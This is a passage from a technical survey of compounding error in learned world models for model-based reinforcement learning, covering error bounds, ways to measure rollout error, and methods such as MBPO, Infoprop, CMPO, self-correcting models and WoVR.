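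In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved the same bound for random transitions. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They also showed that $L$ can be the smaller of two constants, the learned model's and the real environment's. To get the environment's constant, one adds and subtracts $f(\hat s_k,a_k)$ instead, but the one-step error in the formula is then the error at imagined states. A low error on recorded states therefore supports only the version with the model's constant, even if the environment's constant is smaller.

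### Growth without missing data

Errors can grow in this way even when the data cover every state the rollout visits. Consider a point on a circle of circumference 1 whose position, measured along the circle, doubles at every step. Suppose the data cover the whole circle densely and the model's one-step predictions are off by 0.0001 everywhere. Every imagined state is on the circle, so the rollout never leaves the support of the data. But the error roughly doubles at each step and reaches 0.41 after 12 steps, when the largest possible distance is 0.5. More data of the same kind would help only by reducing the one-step error, and halving that error would delay the same accumulated error by only about one step.

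Common test environments behave somewhat like this. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how quickly nearby states separate in simulated control tasks when a trained agent chooses the actions. DreamerV3 and two agents without a learned model, SAC and TD3, all produced chaotic motion in three tasks with a walking robot and one with a running "cheetah". When DreamerV3 controlled the walking task, two starting states 0.0001 apart led to clearly different trajectories. Both trajectories came from the simulator, so the learned transition model did not cause the divergence. A one-step model error of 0.0001 would grow in the same way.

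Such a rollout may still be useful. If the imagined walker is half a stride ahead of the real one but walks at the right speed, the predicted reward is about right even though the states no longer match.

The actor also affects how fast errors grow. Suppose the true transition is $s'=1.1s+a$. Replaying the imagined actions exactly makes an error grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. But if the actor chooses $a=-0.3s$ from the current state in both the model and the environment, then $s'=0.8s$, and an error of 0.01 added at each step accumulates to at most 0.05. An actor with $a=0.1s$ would raise the factor to 1.2. For this reason, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the return gap with a constant that describes the policy and the model together. A growth rate measured with an earlier actor may not hold for the current one.

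### From state error to lost return

A second classical result, the simulation lemma, bounds the return gap directly. It measures one-step error by the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most $\delta$ for every state and action, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward head is perfect.

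Imagine the model and the real environment running side by side from the same state with the same policy. As long as they are in the same state, the random draws can be arranged so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such an arrangement is known as a coupling, and it doesn't alter the behaviour of either process on its own. After $t$ steps the two are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. While they are together they receive equal rewards, and once they have separated the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The return gap is therefore at most

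$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $100-50.3$, or about 50 out of a possible 100.

The common form of the lemma is much looser. It replaces $1-(1-\delta)^t$, the largest possible probability of having separated, with $t\delta$, which gives $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 99 in this case. But $t\delta$ passes 1 after 100 steps, and a probability cannot. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the smaller bound and proved that no better one is possible under these assumptions. (They use a distance twice as large as total variation, so 0.01 here is 0.02 in their notation.)

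Their proof that the bound is tight uses two states. In one process, the first state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it gives the same reward, but each step has a 1% chance of moving to a second state that gives 0 and has no exit. If the second process is the real environment and the model omits the transition to the second state, the model predicts a discounted return of 100, while the true expected return is 50.3. In a one-step test on recorded data, the model would be right 99% of the time.

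By comparison, if the transitions are perfect, a reward head that is wrong by 0.01 at every step can shift the return by at most 1 point. Its errors add up, but they do not change which states come next.

The bound on the gap grows as the discount approaches 1. At DreamerV3's $\gamma=0.997$, the same 1% error permits a gap of 256 out of a maximum of 333. Guaranteeing a gap below a tenth of the maximum requires $\delta$ below about 0.0011 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.0003 at $\gamma=0.997$. For a policy chosen inside the model, Lobel and Parr show only that the loss against the best real policy is at most twice the bound. With a 1% error at $\gamma=0.99$, that is twice 49.7, nearly the maximum of 100.

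For continuous states, total variation is often too strict. Two exact predictions that differ by a millionth have a total variation distance of 1, just like two predictions at opposite ends of the room. The Lipschitz argument takes account of distance. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance between states, Asadi and colleagues bound the gap by

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

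which is finite only if $\gamma L<1$. Here $L$ has to include the actor's reactions. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $K_R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 9 for $L=0.9$ and 99 for $L=1$. For $L=1.1$ the formula gives no bound at all.

### Recording the error curves

All these bounds are worst cases, and nobody can read the true $L$ of a large network off its weights. What one can do is measure how the error grows:

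1. Set aside whole episodes that had no part in training the model, and pick a few hundred starting points from early, middle and late in them.
2. From each start, run the model on its own predictions under the recorded actions. Record the distance to the encoded real state at every step. This is the rollout error.
3. Along the same episodes, restart the model from the real state at every step and record the one-step error.
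4. Repeat both measurements with actions from the current actor. The replay used to split the return gap supplies the real states.
5. Plot the median and a high percentile against the step number. Divide by the typical distance between two unrelated real states, so that a value near 1 means the prediction has become about as good as a random guess.

In an agent such as Dreamer, restarting means restoring everything the agent retains from earlier steps as well as the encoding of the last image. If the environment is random, the plot should also show the distance between two real replays of the same actions as a baseline.

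| One-step error from real states | Rollout error | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low and flat | Rises ever faster | The model amplifies small errors |
| Low and flat | Rises, then levels off well below 1 | The model damps its errors |
| Rises with the step number | Rises | Later states are harder to predict |
| High from the start | High from the start | The one-step predictions are the problem |
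| Low for recorded actions, high for the actor's | Far higher for the actor's actions | Support extrapolation |

The recursion at the start of this section also suggests a direct way to measure growth. At each step, one can feed the model both the imagined and the real state with the same action, then divide the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. This ratio is the factor by which the model stretched the existing error at that step, and it may be far below the worst-case $L$. If the model samples its predictions, both runs should use the same random numbers.

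Estimating the growth rate from the curve takes more care. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the slope of the error curve from a similar recursion and applies it only where the constant one-step error no longer dominates. From there on, the error grows roughly like $L^k$. In the example with $L=1.1$, the error grows by an average factor of 1.14 per step between steps 10 and 20, and 1.10 between steps 30 and 40. A curve close to 1 can't be used to estimate the growth rate either, because it has to flatten there regardless of the model. If squared errors are plotted instead, they grow by a factor of $L^2$ per step.

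Error curves for recorded actions can differ greatly from those for the actor's actions. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) compared errors under random, medium and expert action sequences. Models trained on random behaviour stayed stable under random actions, but their errors exploded under the actions of better policies unless the networks used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. As an agent improves, its actions will become more like those of the better policies.

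Distance between latent states has no natural unit, and it can shrink because the encoder has discarded information. It is therefore safer to also plot the error in the predicted reward and in decoded quantities such as object positions. Ensemble disagreement is a poor substitute for these errors because it can stay low in a latent rollout that has drifted. The error curve is also not enough to determine how long rollouts should be, because shorter rollouts rely more on the critic.

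### Which properties of a system affect the growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra made the most systematic measurements of this kind in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022). They trained neural networks to predict simple artificial systems in which they could vary one property at a time. The basic system was linear, with three state variables. Its main setting was the eigenvalue, the factor by which the system multiplies a deviation at each step in the long run. They trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on another 100.

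The eigenvalue mattered most. When it was clearly below 1, the error levelled off within a few steps. Values below 0.25 all gave similar error curves. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not plot them.

Other properties affected the size of the error more than its growth rate. Noise in the system raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables increased the growth rate only if the larger system also amplified deviations more. With that amplification held fixed, the error started higher but grew at the same rate. Network size and training settings had little effect on the error in the artificial system. On simulated robots, the choice of model sometimes had a large effect, but the best model varied from robot to robot.

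They also restarted the models from real states along each trajectory, as in step 3 above. On the simulated robots, the one-step error fell over time as the controllers brought the robots to rest near their targets, where the training data were densest. So the rollout curves did not rise because later states were harder to predict.

These results also show how loose the Lipschitz bound can be. $L$ is the most that a system can stretch any deviation in a single step, while the eigenvalues describe what happens over many steps. Consider the system

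$$s'=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}s$$

Both eigenvalues of the transition matrix are 0.5, but one step can stretch a deviation by a factor of 1.21. If the model adds an error of 0.01 at each step, the Lipschitz bound on the accumulated error is about 590 after 50 steps, while the actual error never exceeds 0.06.

Lambert and colleagues found that errors often levelled off, but noted that in most cases the predictions were by then already useless for control. Step counts are also not comparable between systems that run at different speeds. On recordings from a 27-gram quadrotor, a model trained on data sampled less often was more accurate at the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. The study predates most current agents. It used measured positions and velocities, not latent states, and did not train an actor inside the models.

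### Errors that all actions share

An error curve counts every prediction error, but only errors that change which option looks best do harm. Suppose two actions lead to positions 1 and 2, and a higher position earns more reward. A model that predicts 4 and 5 has a mean squared error of 9 but still ranks the actions correctly, while a model that predicts 1.6 and 1.4 has an error of only 0.36 but ranks them in the wrong order.

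Min, Li and colleagues (2026) put this idea to the test in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They started $K$ different action sequences from exactly the same simulator state. Let $z_j$ be the real latent state at the end of sequence $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$ over all the sequences. The mean squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

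$$\frac1K\sum_j\|p_j-z_j\|^2=\underbrace{\|\bar p-\bar z\|^2}_{\text{shared by all actions}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j\big\|(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\|^2}_{\text{error in the differences}}$$

In the example, the first model has only shared error and the second has only errors in the differences.

The main experiment covered four kinds of latent model, including DreamerV3, on PushT, TwoRoom, Cube and Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to reach a target. Each task had 256 starts, with 300 action sequences per start. Min and colleagues used the real outcomes to correct only the shared error or only the differences. They then ranked the sequences by their latent distance to the goal and compared this ranking with the true physical distances.

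The shared part of the prediction error was larger than the differences in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the differences gave both a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more prediction error. On Reacher, for example, the rank correlation for the model DINO-WM was 0.24 higher after correcting the differences than after correcting the shared part. The results for the other eight were unclear on at least one of the two measures. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better on either measure in any combination.

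Shared errors can still be harmful. In a separate test with another model, LeWorldModel, the planner executed the average of its top-ranked sequences, and correcting the shared error worked better on PushT and Reacher. In the example above, if the task is to reach position 2 instead of going as high as possible, a planner using the model that predicts 4 and 5 chooses the first action, which is the wrong one. A shift common to all actions cancels out when the reward is linear in the state, but it can reverse the ranking of actions when the score is a distance to a goal.

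The usual squared-error loss can make the predicted differences between actions less accurate. When the model can't reliably predict which way an action will push the state, predicting a smaller push lowers the squared error. On PushT, further training with this loss shrank the predicted differences at 20 model steps from 71% of their true size to 25%, and did not clearly improve their direction. Another training objective lowered the total error at 20 steps but increased the error in the differences.

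Errors in the differences also grow along a rollout. For DreamerV3 on PushT, Min and colleagues divided the error in the differences by the size of the true differences, so a model that predicted no effect of the action would score 1. DreamerV3 scored 0.84 after one model step, which covers five environment steps, and 1.34 after five model steps. At that point, ignoring the action would have been more accurate by this measure. The predicted differences had the right size but pointed in the wrong direction.

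The two parts are therefore worth plotting as separate curves whenever a simulator allows several action sequences from the same state. Their proportions depend on the sequences compared. With four varied sequences per start instead of 300 from a planner, the differences made up 49% to 76% of the error. It is also unclear whether reducing this part improves an agent. In 72 training runs with six objectives, some objectives reduced it, but none of those tested in a planner brought a confirmed gain in success over ordinary training of the same length. On Reacher, an 8% improvement in the differences accompanied a change in success of −2.3 percentage points (uncertainty range −8.1 to 3.5). The study used planners that search for a goal, and an actor trained on a reward head might respond differently.

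### Is compounding a special weakness of learned models?

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) argues that theory does not support practitioners' common claim that errors compound worse in model-based agents than in model-free ones. By the simulation lemma, for a given one-step error and maximum return, the return gap grows at most linearly with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Almost every method that learns from single transitions does at least as badly. When the task is to find a good policy rather than evaluate one, the error bounds for popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the horizon.

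Jiang attributes the problem to the one-step error itself. The lemma requires a small total variation distance, but many agents use a model that predicts a single next state and train it on squared distance. Suppose a ball moves one metre left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest squared error is that it stays in the middle, which never happens. The total variation distance is already 1 after a single step, so limiting the rollout length can't fix the error. A model that samples left or right with equal probability would be correct.

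Squared distance is still a reasonable loss if the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Smoothness depends on the growth factor $L$. A small deviation in the state grows by a factor of up to $L$ per step, so it can change the discounted return by up to $K_R/(1-\gamma L)$ times its size. Multiplying this factor by the discounted sum of one-step errors, $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, gives the bound of Asadi, Misra and Littman. When $\gamma L$ reaches 1, the value function may no longer be smooth, and squared distance loses its justification.

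The objection is therefore correct as a comparison between methods, but the curves are still useful. It also gives a reason to check whether single predictions from real states are themselves states that could occur. If they are not, the model needs a different loss or a way to represent several outcomes. The lemma also averages the one-step error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, so its guarantee is of little use for an actor that reaches states and actions outside the data.

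### Does the model leave out the physics?

*Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) questions compounding error as a general explanation because the term does not specify what kind of error is compounding. It proposes that learned models continue positions and velocities smoothly without reproducing the forces behind them, such as friction and contact with the ground.

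One study tested DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. It used the body's height and vertical speed to compute a residual, which is the difference between each next state and the one that constant velocity would have produced. This residual jumps when a foot hits the ground. The study then varied the floor's friction over 13 values, from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal level. The trained agent's score fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 on the most slippery floor.

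Over 64 steps, the residual in the simulator rose as friction fell. A log-log fit gave a slope of −0.22 (uncertainty range −0.30 to −0.14). In the imagined rollouts the slope was −0.01 (range −0.10 to 0.08), and two more training runs gave similar results. The imagined walker moved much the same way at every friction level. A model trained on the full range of friction also gave a flat line, so missing data did not explain this.

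The model may not have had enough information to infer the floor's friction. Each imagined rollout began from five observations, which span an eighth of a second, less than one stride. Slipping took much longer to show even in the simulator, where the residual did not respond clearly to friction until between 32 and 64 steps. The difference between the imagined and real slopes was also too uncertain to establish for the model trained on varied friction. The experiment covers one simulated body and one type of model.

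The word "kinematic" does not fit the result perfectly either. A model that merely continued the motion would have had a residual of zero, but over 16 steps the imagined rollouts departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as the real ones did. Schäfer and colleagues base their argument on the missing response to friction, not on the size of this residual.

They also accept that their explanation is compatible with compounding, as the recursion shows. A model that ignores friction makes a small error in the same direction at every step on a slippery floor. The missing friction determines the size and direction of $\epsilon$, while $L$ determines how that error grows or shrinks over later steps. Limiting the growth would not add friction to the model, so the two problems need different fixes. An average over all conditions could hide such an error, so the error curves should be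 plotted separately for each floor, load or speed that matters. The rollouts should also start from observation histories of different lengths. If a longer history removes the error, the model can represent friction but needed more observations to detect it.

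## Limiting the growth of transition errors

If the error curves show that small errors grow along the rollout, the bound $e_n\le\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})$ suggests reducing $n$, $L$ or $\epsilon$. Shorter rollouts and models that predict several steps in one call both reduce $n$, the number of times the model takes its own output as input. Training the model to correct its own earlier errors reduces $L$, the factor by which the model multiplies an existing error. More data or a larger network may reduce the one-step error $\epsilon$, but with $L=1.1$, halving $\epsilon$ lets the rollout run at most about seven steps longer before the bound reaches the same value.

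### Short rollouts from real states

The standard way to keep rollouts short comes from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Its method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), uses branched rollouts. MBPO picks real states at random from the recorded experience, runs the current actor in the model for $k$ steps from each, and stores the imagined transitions in a second dataset. An ordinary actor and critic then train on these transitions.

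The branches start from real states throughout an episode, so even short ones reach situations that occur late in it. With $L=1.1$ and a one-step error of 0.01, a single 50-step rollout can be off by 11.6. Ten five-step branches, one from every fifth real state, cover the same 50 steps and are never off by more than about 0.06.

The recorded data have two uses here, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out: they train the model and they supply the starting states. The longer the branches, the more the imagined data can differ from the recorded data. Janner and colleagues' worst-case bound on the return gap reflects this. It contains the term

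$$2r_{\max}\,\frac{k}{1-\gamma}\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the actor has changed since it collected the data. The term grows in proportion to $k$. Taken literally, the analysis favours real data from older actors over any imagined data from the current one. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how well it generalised to newer actors, which went better than the worst case.

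The critic must still estimate the rewards after the branch ends. With a constant reward and $\gamma=0.99$, its estimate makes up 95% of the predicted return with a five-step rollout and 37% with a 100-step rollout. In MBPO, the critic's share does not depend on the rollout length $k$, because each training target is one reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. Instead, $k$ determines which states the critic trains on.

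This division of labour lets short branches serve a long-term goal, which *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) considers a strong advantage over planners that only look a fixed number of steps ahead. Without a value for the last state, the actor would neglect rewards beyond the end of the branch. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* proves that branching greatly reduces the error in the predicted reward, but in the limiting case of the shortest branches, the best policy ignores future rewards. A critic prevents this only if its values are accurate, and short rollouts can themselves introduce value errors.

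### Stopping when too much error has accumulated

MBPO sets $k$ by a fixed schedule, so every branch has the same length even if the model is accurate in one region and poor in another. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduces Infoprop, which lets each rollout run until its estimated error becomes too large. Infoprop needs an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances estimate the randomness of the environment, and differences between the means indicate a lack of data.

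The usual method, trajectory sampling, picks a network at random at every step and samples the next state from its prediction. This treats the networks' disagreement as if it were randomness in the environment, so the imagined states spread out too widely. Infoprop tries to remove the excess. For a single state variable, one step works as follows:

1. Each of the $E$ networks predicts a mean $\hat\mu_e$ and a variance $\hat\Sigma_e$.
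2. The program combines them into one prediction, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise:

$$\bar\Sigma=\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\hat\Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\Sigma\,\frac1E\sum_e\hat\Sigma_e^{-1}\hat\mu_e$$

3. It computes the disagreement $\Sigma^\Delta=\frac1E\sum_e(\hat\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$.
4. It draws a sample $\hat s$, much as trajectory sampling does.
5. It moves the sample towards the combined mean. With $K=\bar\Sigma/(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^\Delta)$, it draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\bar\Sigma$.
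6. It calculates the entropy of this distribution, which measures in bits how uncertain the real next state remains once $\hat s$ is known. The rollout stops if the entropy of this step exceeds a threshold $\lambda_1$, or if the sum over all steps so far exceeds $\lambda_2$.

Suppose the environment's noise has a variance of 1 and the disagreement between the networks has a variance of 0.25. Trajectory sampling then produces a total variance of 1.25. In Infoprop, $K$ is 0.8, so it moves a sample from 2 units above the mean to 1.6 and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.2. The resulting variance is $0.8^2\times1.25+0.2=1$, the same as in the environment. If the networks agree exactly, $K$ is 1 and the sample stays where it is.

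After each round of model training, the program calculates the entropy of one-step predictions for all recorded transitions and sets $\lambda_1$ to the 99th percentile and $\lambda_2$ to 100 times the first percentile. A rollout can therefore last about 100 steps if every prediction is among the model's best, and about 50 if each step loses twice as much information. The program applies the thresholds to each state variable separately and stops the rollout as soon as any variable exceeds a threshold.

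Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the distribution of real states in the plotted variable. MBPO's rollouts spread much more widely, though its schedule set them to 11 steps at that point in training. MACURA, an earlier adaptive method from the same group, stops a rollout when the uncertainty of a single step is too high, or after 10 steps at most. When the cap was raised to 100, its long rollouts also drifted. An agent trained with Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on the four main tasks and clearly beat MBPO.

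More accurate imagined data did not always improve the agent. On a simulated humanoid, returns became unstable late in training even though the imagined states still resembled the real ones. Drops in return coincided with peaks in the critic's loss. On the hopper, lowering the percentile for $\lambda_1$ from 99 to 97 gave the most accurate data but unstable returns, and raising it to 99.99 made learning more stable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits to clean data. Adding layer normalization to the actor and critic made training stable even with the strictest threshold, which fits this explanation.

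The method also assumes that the networks' errors cancel on average. If every network fails to model the same effect, such as friction, their predictions agree and neither threshold is reached. Comparing the stopping points with the error in real replays would reveal this shared error.

### Predicting several steps at once

A multi-step model takes a state and a sequence of actions and predicts the outcome directly, without using its own intermediate predictions as inputs. Asadi, Kim and colleagues proposed such a model in the 2019 paper that explains the two sources of rollout error. The proposal doesn't specify where the action sequence comes from. An ordinary actor can't supply it in advance, because it needs each state as input to choose the next action.

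Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, solve this by changing the actor as well. In their method, CMPO, the actor chooses $H$ actions at once from the current latent state $z_t$, and the transition model predicts the next $H$ latent states in one call:

$$a_{t:t+H-1}=\pi(z_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1:t+H}=\hat f(z_t,a_{t:t+H-1})$$

The predicted return is the sum of the rewards for the first $H-1$ steps and the critic's value for the state-action pair that follows. The actor improves by following the gradient of this sum through a single model call. In the real environment, the agent carries out only the first action of each chunk and then chooses a new chunk, so it can still react to what happens. The networks are mostly those of TD-MPC2, apart from the larger inputs and outputs.

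Song and colleagues tested CMPO on 19 tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions has to walk, climb stairs or handle objects. Over three training runs per task, CMPO had a higher average score than TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and three other methods. Training for 200,000 steps on the walking task took 1.74 hours, compared with 3.57 for TD-MPC2, and choosing an action took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 40.8. Much of the difference in action time comes from leaving out TD-MPC2's planner. Adding the planner back raised the running score from 629 to 865 but slightly lowered the walking score. Song and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to make a four-legged robot stand on its hind legs, then ran it on a real robot. The robot stayed up for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 with SAC, but this is too few trials to be sure of a difference.

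The chunk models had lower prediction error than a one-step model, and their error grew more slowly with each further step. Accuracy still limited chunk length. Scores were best with chunks of two or four steps and fell at five. The main experiments used chunks of three steps.

Directly predicting many steps ahead remains difficult when the environment itself amplifies small differences. In the earlier example of a point on a circle whose position doubles at every step, a tiny error in the starting position also doubles at every step, even if the model reproduces the true motion exactly and predicts all the steps in one call.

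Smaller prediction errors also seem unlikely to explain most of CMPO's success. When Song and colleagues kept the chunked actor but used a one-step model, the walking score fell from 954 to 22 and the running score from 629 to 10. Errors that build up over three steps are unlikely to cause such a large drop, particularly since TD-MPC2 works with a one-step model. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to gradients, which become unstable when they pass through repeated model calls. Gradient size fluctuated strongly in an earlier method that differentiates step-by-step rollouts, but stayed steady in CMPO. CMPO is therefore better suited to addressing unstable gradients than rollouts that drift after dozens of steps.

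Chunks also have a drawback in the imagined rollout, because the actor chooses all the actions in a chunk before observing the result of the first. In an environment with random disturbances, the predicted return can be too low for a policy that would adjust its actions after each step.

### Training on the model's own predictions

Ordinary training teaches a model what happens after real states, but in a rollout its inputs are slightly wrong states. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) analyses a way to train for this situation. The program runs the model from a recorded state under the recorded actions, which gives an imagined state $\hat s_k$ alongside each real state $s_k$. It then adds a second kind of training example:

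$$\text{ordinary: }(s_k,a_k)\mapsto s_{k+1},\qquad\text{self-correcting: }(\hat s_k,a_k)\mapsto s_{k+1}$$

Suppose a robot is at position 3, the model wrongly places it at 3.4, and the next action moves it one unit to the right. A model that has learned the true rule predicts 4.4 and keeps the error of 0.4. The self-correcting example teaches the model to predict 4 from 3.4, which removes the error. This training reduces the inherited part of the rollout error for the mistakes the model tends to make.

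This training works best when incorrect states look different from real ones, such as an imagined image that contains half an object. If the robot can really be at 3.4, the true next position from there is 4.4, and the two kinds of example contradict each other. With equal weights and squared loss, the model would predict 4.2, which is wrong in both cases. The one-step error can therefore rise while the rollout error falls. Talvitie argues that a model's ability to self-correct is more closely related to the agent's performance than its one-step error is.

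Random environments cause another problem, because the imagined and real sequences can diverge by chance even if the model is perfect. Training would then teach the model to jump from one valid course of events to another. Talvitie's performance guarantees apply to an algorithm for deterministic environments. Frauenknecht and colleagues also object that self-correcting and multi-step models take considerable extra effort to train, and that simpler one-step models often achieve the best results.

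Adding noise to the inputs during training is a similar method that takes less computation. The model learns to predict real outcomes from slightly noisy inputs, but the noise is random and may not resemble the model's own errors.

### Robot training inside a video model

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these defences. It improves robot policies that choose actions from camera images and a written instruction. The transition model is a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, which takes the policy's actions and produces the next few frames. A second network estimates from the frames whether the robot has succeeded. Because the generator continues from its own frames, objects can drift or disappear, and the policy may be rewarded for a grasp that would fail in reality.

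WoVR limits the error in four ways:

- The generator always receives the real first frame of the episode along with the four most recent frames. This keeps the layout of the scene fixed.
- During training, the recent frames contain some noise, while the first frame stays clean.
- Some rollouts start near the point where the original policy tends to fail. The generator receives the real frames from just before that point and does not have to imagine everything that led up to it.
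- After a first round of policy training, the improved policy runs in the real environment, and the generator trains on the new recordings.

Starting rollouts near a failure is a form of branched rollout with chosen starting points. It concentrates accurate predictions on the moments that determine whether the task succeeds. Jiang and colleagues set one starting time per task, which takes little effort but may miss failures that occur at other times.

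WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each method could use 2,500 runs in LIBERO itself for each group of ten tasks. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model, reached 50.9%, and training directly in the environment reached 44.6%. On the group with the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO brought no improvement. Average success also rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one real robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, with 30 trials per task.

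For two of the LIBERO groups, Jiang and colleagues removed individual parts of the method:

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy before training in the model | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Full WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| No starts near failures | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| No runs from the improved policy, 2,500 from the original one | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| No runs from the improved policy, 1,500 from the original one | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

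Starting near failures added 2.8 percentage points. Adding 1,000 runs from the original policy to the first 1,500 added 1.7 points, whereas adding 1,000 runs from the improved policy added 6.7. Both datasets were the same size, so the difference came from the type of data, which suggests that part of the remaining problem was support extrapolation. This is consistent with the learning curves, where success in the model could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind before the generator received the new runs. The comparison has no uncertainty ranges, so the smaller differences are less reliable.

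A separate test used the Fréchet video distance, for which lower is better, to measure how closely long generated videos resembled real ones. Over 512 frames, removing the fixed first frame raised the distance from 73 to 124, while removing the noise raised it only to 77. Over 256 frames, the version without noise scored slightly better on this measure but worse on the three others. The tests did not include training policies with generators that lacked the first frame or the noise, so they do not show how much the first frame contributes to policy success. A fixed first frame should help less if the camera moves with the robot. Jiang and colleagues say they have not yet explored mobile robots or much longer tasks.

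### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan safely

None of these methods guarantees that the remaining error is harmless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a guarantee of this kind, which it calls a safe horizon. It concerns the worst kind of disagreement, in which reality prefers policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ by more than a tolerance $\tau$ and the model prefers $\pi'$ to $\pi$ by more than $\tau$. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward function is correct, and the total variation distance between predicted and true next states is at most $\delta$ for every state and action. No such pair of policies exists if

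$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le H(\tau,\delta)=\frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, which depends on the discount and not on the number of steps in an imagined rollout. For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $H=1+1/\sqrt\delta$:

| Error $\delta$ | Longest safe effective horizon | Discount $\gamma$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.969 |
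| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 would require an error of about 0.000009.

If both preferences exceed $\tau$, the model's errors on the two policies' returns add up to more than $2\tau$, so at least one of the errors exceeds $\tau$. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma bounds this error for every policy, so the disagreement is impossible whenever the bound is at most $\tau$. The paper also gives an example in which the model confuses the effects of two actions and the disagreement reaches the bound exactly, so no better general guarantee exists.

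To see why a model ten times better allows only about three times the horizon, write $h$ for the effective horizon and solve for the largest permitted error:

$$\delta=\frac{\tau}{(h-1)(h-\tau)}$$

A longer horizon $h$ gives the model more steps in which to make a mistake, and each mistake affects more of the later rewards. For long horizons, doubling $h$ without increasing the error in the predicted return therefore requires cutting the transition error per step to about a quarter. Cutting it to a tenth allows a horizon longer by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2.

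This square-root rule applies to a fixed tolerance. The largest possible return grows with the horizon, so the same loss becomes a smaller fraction of it. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest return, the permitted error becomes $1/(9(h-1))$, and a model with a tenth of the error allows about ten times the horizon.

Even within the safe horizon, the real loss can exceed $\tau$. With a tolerance of $\tau = 1$, the theorem still allows the worse policy to score 0.1 higher in the model and earn 1.9 less in reality. This does not count as a violation because only one of the two differences exceeds 1.

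The bound can also be far too loose. In small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, a model with $\delta=0.81$ reversed policies by at most 0.66, while the theorem's bound was 8.79. Another model had a smaller error, $\delta=0.64$, but reversed policies by up to 4.35. The worst error alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm a particular model does.

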